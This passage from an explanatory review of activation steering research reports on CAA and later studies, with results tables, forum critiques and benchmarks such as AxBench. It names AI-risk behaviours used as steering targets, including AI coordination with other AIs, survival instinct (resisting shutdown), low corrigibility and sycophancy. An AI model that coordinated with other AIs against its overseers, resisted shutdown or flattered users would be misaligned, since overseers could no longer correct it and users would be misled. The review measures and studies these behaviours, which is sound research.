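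Turner also argued that CAA and finetuning work differently. Once finetuning has taught a model to answer A with near certainty, the model can learn nothing more from that question. But the activations after A and after B still differ, so the pair can contribute to a vector. A commenter suggested a simpler explanation for part of CAA's advantage. CAA gives every pair equal weight, while finetuning learns less from answers the model already considers likely. If a model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, a finetuning run could compensate by weighting B four times as heavily. The team's experiment didn't include this adjustment, which would make the comparison fairer.

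Greenblatt later accepted that steering sometimes needs fewer examples than finetuning. But he wasn't much interested in whether a method generalizes from multiple-choice questions to free text, because he cared more about tasks where human supervisors make mistakes.

Commenters also criticised the comparison with prompting. The team had shown the model a few example answers, and the supposedly non-sycophantic examples seemed to make the 13-billion-parameter model slightly more sycophantic. One commenter suggested telling the model not to be sycophantic. An author agreed that the criticism was fair, and said that every experiment had used the same system prompt (standing instructions for the model), which already asked it to be honest, and that they planned to vary it in future. The ACL version compares CAA with system prompts written for each behaviour. The forum thread may have led to this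 change, but the reason given in the paper is that examples had worked less well than system prompts in early experiments.

### What the ACL paper measured

Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat. Three were sycophancy, hallucination (stating made-up facts) and refusal. The other four came from research on AI risk: coordinating with other AIs, corrigibility (accepting correction), preferring immediate rewards, and survival instinct. They used 290 to 1,000 pairs to build each vector and 50 new questions to test it. Steering worked best at layer 13 in the smaller model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the larger one.

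The table below shows the average probability that the 13B model gave to the answer matching each behaviour. The steered columns use a multiplier of 1.

| Behaviour | Neither | System prompt | Steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Immediate reward | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
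| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

For five of the seven behaviours, steering and prompting together did better than either alone. When a prompt already discouraged the behaviour, subtracting the vector lowered the score further for six of the seven. This is good evidence that steering can add to a prompt, but weaker evidence that it beats prompting, since the prompts were only a sentence long and the authors acknowledge that better ones might exist.

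Adding the sycophancy vector made the sycophantic choice slightly less likely in the 13B model and lowered its probability from 0.69 to 0.62 in the 7B model. The paper nevertheless describes CAA as consistently steering multiple-choice answers for all the behaviours. The label "survival instinct" is misleading, because the rating instructions for free-text answers give the highest score to a model that is happy to be switched off.

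For free-text answers, GPT-4 rated how strongly each response showed the behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 10. These are the 7B model's scores, with finetuning towards the behaviour:

| Behaviour | Neither | Steering | Finetuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 0.26 | 0.94 | 3.66 | 3.42 |
| Corrigibility | 2.82 | 4.70 | 6.49 | 7.28 |
| Hallucination | 3.28 | 3.84 | 5.12 | 5.80 |
| Immediate reward | 1.65 | 4.38 | 3.50 | 6.16 |
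| Survival instinct | 4.75 | 5.66 | 8.86 | 8.80 |
| Sycophancy | 0.58 | 1.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Refusal | 4.62 | 4.62 | 5.34 | 4.42 |

Finetuning alone had more effect than steering alone on five behaviours. Steering added to the effect of finetuning in both directions for corrigibility, hallucination and immediate reward. For refusal, adding the vector after finetuning undid the gain from finetuning. Turner's prediction therefore held for some behaviours but not in general.

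The authors attribute the zero for sycophancy to finetuning's failure to generalize from multiple-choice questions to free text. But their appendix shows that this finetuned model chose the sycophantic letter on only 44% of new multiple-choice questions, so it hadn't learned the original task either. They report accuracy above 90% on most of the test sets, but in their own figures only six of the 14 finetuned models exceed 90%. They acknowledge that they didn't tune the finetuning settings and that a better-trained baseline would leave less for CAA to add.

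Turner had asked in August for a test on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, and the paper included one. The 13B model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63, and with steering this ranged from 0.57 to 0.65. The authors consider the effect insignificant, but they had reduced each question to two options, so guessing would score 0.50. Subtracting the hallucination vector lowered the probability the most, which removed nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing. On TruthfulQA, subtracting the sycophancy vector raised the 13B model's score from 0.60 to 0.62, and adding it lowered the score to 0.57.

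The paper's acknowledgements thank colleagues and the MATS team but don't mention reviewers, so they don't tie any of these tests to peer review.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

All these figures are averages, which can rise even if steering backfires on many individual questions. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at the questions one by one in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. They tested CAA on 40 multiple-choice datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Their co-authors included Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked on causal scrubbing.

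For each question, they subtracted the logit of the opposite answer from the logit of the matching answer and measured how steering changed the difference. They fitted a line through the results for seven multipliers between −1.5 and 1.5 and called its slope **steerability**. If the difference goes from −2 to 0 to 2 as the multiplier goes from −1 to 0 to 1, steerability is 2. If another question has a steerability of −1, the average of the two is 0.5, even though steering moved the second answer in the wrong direction.

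In several datasets, steering moved the model's answers in the wrong direction on nearly half the questions. The answer letters were part of the reason. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters, as in the two-number example, but the vectors still often worked better when the matching answer had a particular letter, which was B for one corrigibility dataset and A for a dataset about self-awareness. Balancing removes the letter from the average vector, but the model can still respond differently to that vector depending on which letter is right.

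The vectors still worked fairly well when the prompt changed. Datasets that were easy to steer under the original prompt were generally easy under altered prompts too, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Steering transferred less well between prompts that made the unsteered model behave differently. This is a practical problem, because people usually want to steer a model towards something it wouldn't otherwise do. The same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models, which suggests that the behaviour or its examples matter more than the choice of model.

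The main arguments on the forum had been about finetuning and prompting, and the CAA paper reported averages, so the unreliability became clear only with this later test. The letters were a partial exception, since the CAA team had already seen them in its plots.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the failures in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They used 36 of the datasets and the same Llama model, and built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some with instructions or worked examples. Every kind worked on average, and none was clearly best. Steering moved the model the wrong way on about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. This count includes tiny movements, so it doesn't mean a third of the model's answers changed for the worse.

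Two properties of the training examples, both of which researchers can check before steering, predicted success. The first was whether the differences for individual pairs pointed in similar directions. For example, differences of (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) are both close to their average of (1, 0), while differences of (1, 3) and (1, −3) have the same average but are far from it. The second was how cleanly the average direction separated activations for matching answers from those for opposite answers.

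In his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) concluded that a single added vector is too simple to capture behaviours that a model doesn't represent along one direction. That would explain the pattern, but poor data would too. Tan and colleagues had noted that some datasets might be too small or too low in quality, or might mix several behaviours that the model treats separately. Pairs from such a dataset would also point in different directions.

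### AxBench

Multiple-choice tests don't show whether steering is better than asking the model for what one wants. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, ICML 2025) compared steering methods with prompting and finetuning on long free-text answers. The benchmark covers 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and two layers each of Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

A method has to make the model follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. A language model then gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean, which punishes a low score on any part:

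score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and any zero makes the overall score zero. For each concept, the researchers chose the steering strength on five instructions and tested it on five others. They also measured how well each method detects a concept in text, where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
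|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (trains a small edit to the activations) | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA (trains a small set of extra weights) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (trains one direction) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Difference in means, the subtraction CAA uses to compute its vectors, was the best detector of concepts, but its steering score was about a quarter of prompting's. The linear probe detected concepts almost as well but steered even worse. Adding a direction that detects a concept is evidently not always a good way to steer a model toward that concept.

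Prompting's score also rose from about 0.71 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model, while the score for difference in means stayed at about 0.24. Commenters on CAA had suspected that better prompts would do well, and AxBench showed how far prompting could outperform difference in means.

AxBench doesn't test CAA directly, however. CAA's paired texts differ by one letter. In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples that contain the concept, and Gemma wrote the ones without it, in response to other instructions. Subtracting the averages of the two sets therefore also captures differences between the two models' writing. This may have lowered the score for difference in means, but ReFT-r1 learned from the same data and scored more than twice as high. The concepts are also mostly topics, which are easy to request in a prompt, and AxBench doesn't test whether steering adds anything to a prompt.

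### Answer letters and side effects in 2026

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a steering vector carries the meaning of an answer or its letter. They used descriptions of social situations in which a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected, and labelled these options A, B and C. A vector that moves the model from "taboo" to "expected" therefore also moves it from A to C. The researchers then kept the vector fixed and swapped the labels, so that A, for example, meant "expected". A vector that carries the meaning should now favour A, while one that carries the letter should still favour C.

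Steering mostly followed the answer's letter rather than its meaning. With the original labels, it raised the target answer's score relative to its rival by an average of 4.63. After one rearrangement of the labels, it still favoured the old letter by 3.00 but shifted scores away from the target meaning by 0.33. The letter effect was larger than the meaning effect in all five rearrangements. On a dataset of moral judgements, though, the vectors followed the meaning more than the letter.

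Gao and colleagues used one fixed set of labels to build each vector, so the letters couldn't cancel out as they do in a balanced dataset. Their result is therefore stronger evidence of a problem with unbalanced examples than with CAA in general. They also found that multiple-choice scores and free-text answers can lead to different conclusions about the same vector.

Steering towards one behaviour can change others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the rest in three models. Side effects were widespread and often asymmetric. For example, steering towards behaviour A could strengthen B, while steering towards B weakened A. The similarity of two vectors explained at most 23% of these side effects, but a separate forecasting method could predict many of them.

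In 2023, Panickssery warned on the forum that reducing sycophancy could make a model disagreeable. A commenter on the early work also wondered whether steering would make a model contradict users instead of giving everyone the same answer. In 2026, *Playing Devil's Advocate* compared CAA with vectors built for role-playing characters who doubt or scrutinize. These vectors also reduced sycophancy and, unlike CAA, kept the model accurate when the user was right.

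Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured how much steering is possible without much damage to a model's other abilities. The study tested CAA's seven original behaviours on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour, Raj picked the layer and then the strength that had the most effect while lowering scores on three standard tests by at most 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj then tested the same settings on new questions.

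The effects on behaviour held up very well, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the old and new questions. They were also much larger than the effects of random vectors of the same size, so the learned directions mattered. But with the loss limited to 1 point, only 37.5% of the settings still had a real effect and an acceptable loss. That share rose to 72.7% with a limit of 3 points and 76.8% with a limit of 5.

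The 1-point limit was strict because Raj required the lower end of a confidence interval to stay within it. If steering changed whether the model was right on 5% of 1,500 questions, with equal gains and losses, the interval would still extend to a loss of about 1 point, so some settings may have failed only because of statistical uncertainty. Settings that passed could still harm abilities outside the three protected tests, and some effects carried over poorly to free text.

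### Better vectors and a partial defence

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench was unfair to sparse autoencoders because it relied on automatic descriptions of their features, which can be wrong. They instead matched features to tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, steering came close to AxBench's LoRA score but remained behind prompting. They kept only the best matches, so they showed that some features steer well, not that an autoencoder has a good feature for any concept a user might choose. They also think the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, since developers train models specifically to follow instructions, but they accept that it matters for most practical uses.

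Other researchers have kept CAA's contrasting examples but changed how they use them. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) tested a nonlinear method on three of the CAA behaviours while a system prompt told the model to do the opposite. Compared with adding a single vector, the method raised the probability of the intended answer by about 10 points for corrigibility, 11 for hallucination and 9 for immediate reward. The test used only 50 multiple-choice questions per behaviour.

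*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) has the broadest results in favour of steering. Its method beat every other activation-based method in all 12 combinations of model and task. On AxBench, it scored 75% to 151% higher than difference in means, though prompting was still the best method. The new method beat prompting on TruthfulQA, BIG5 and Emotion in all three models.
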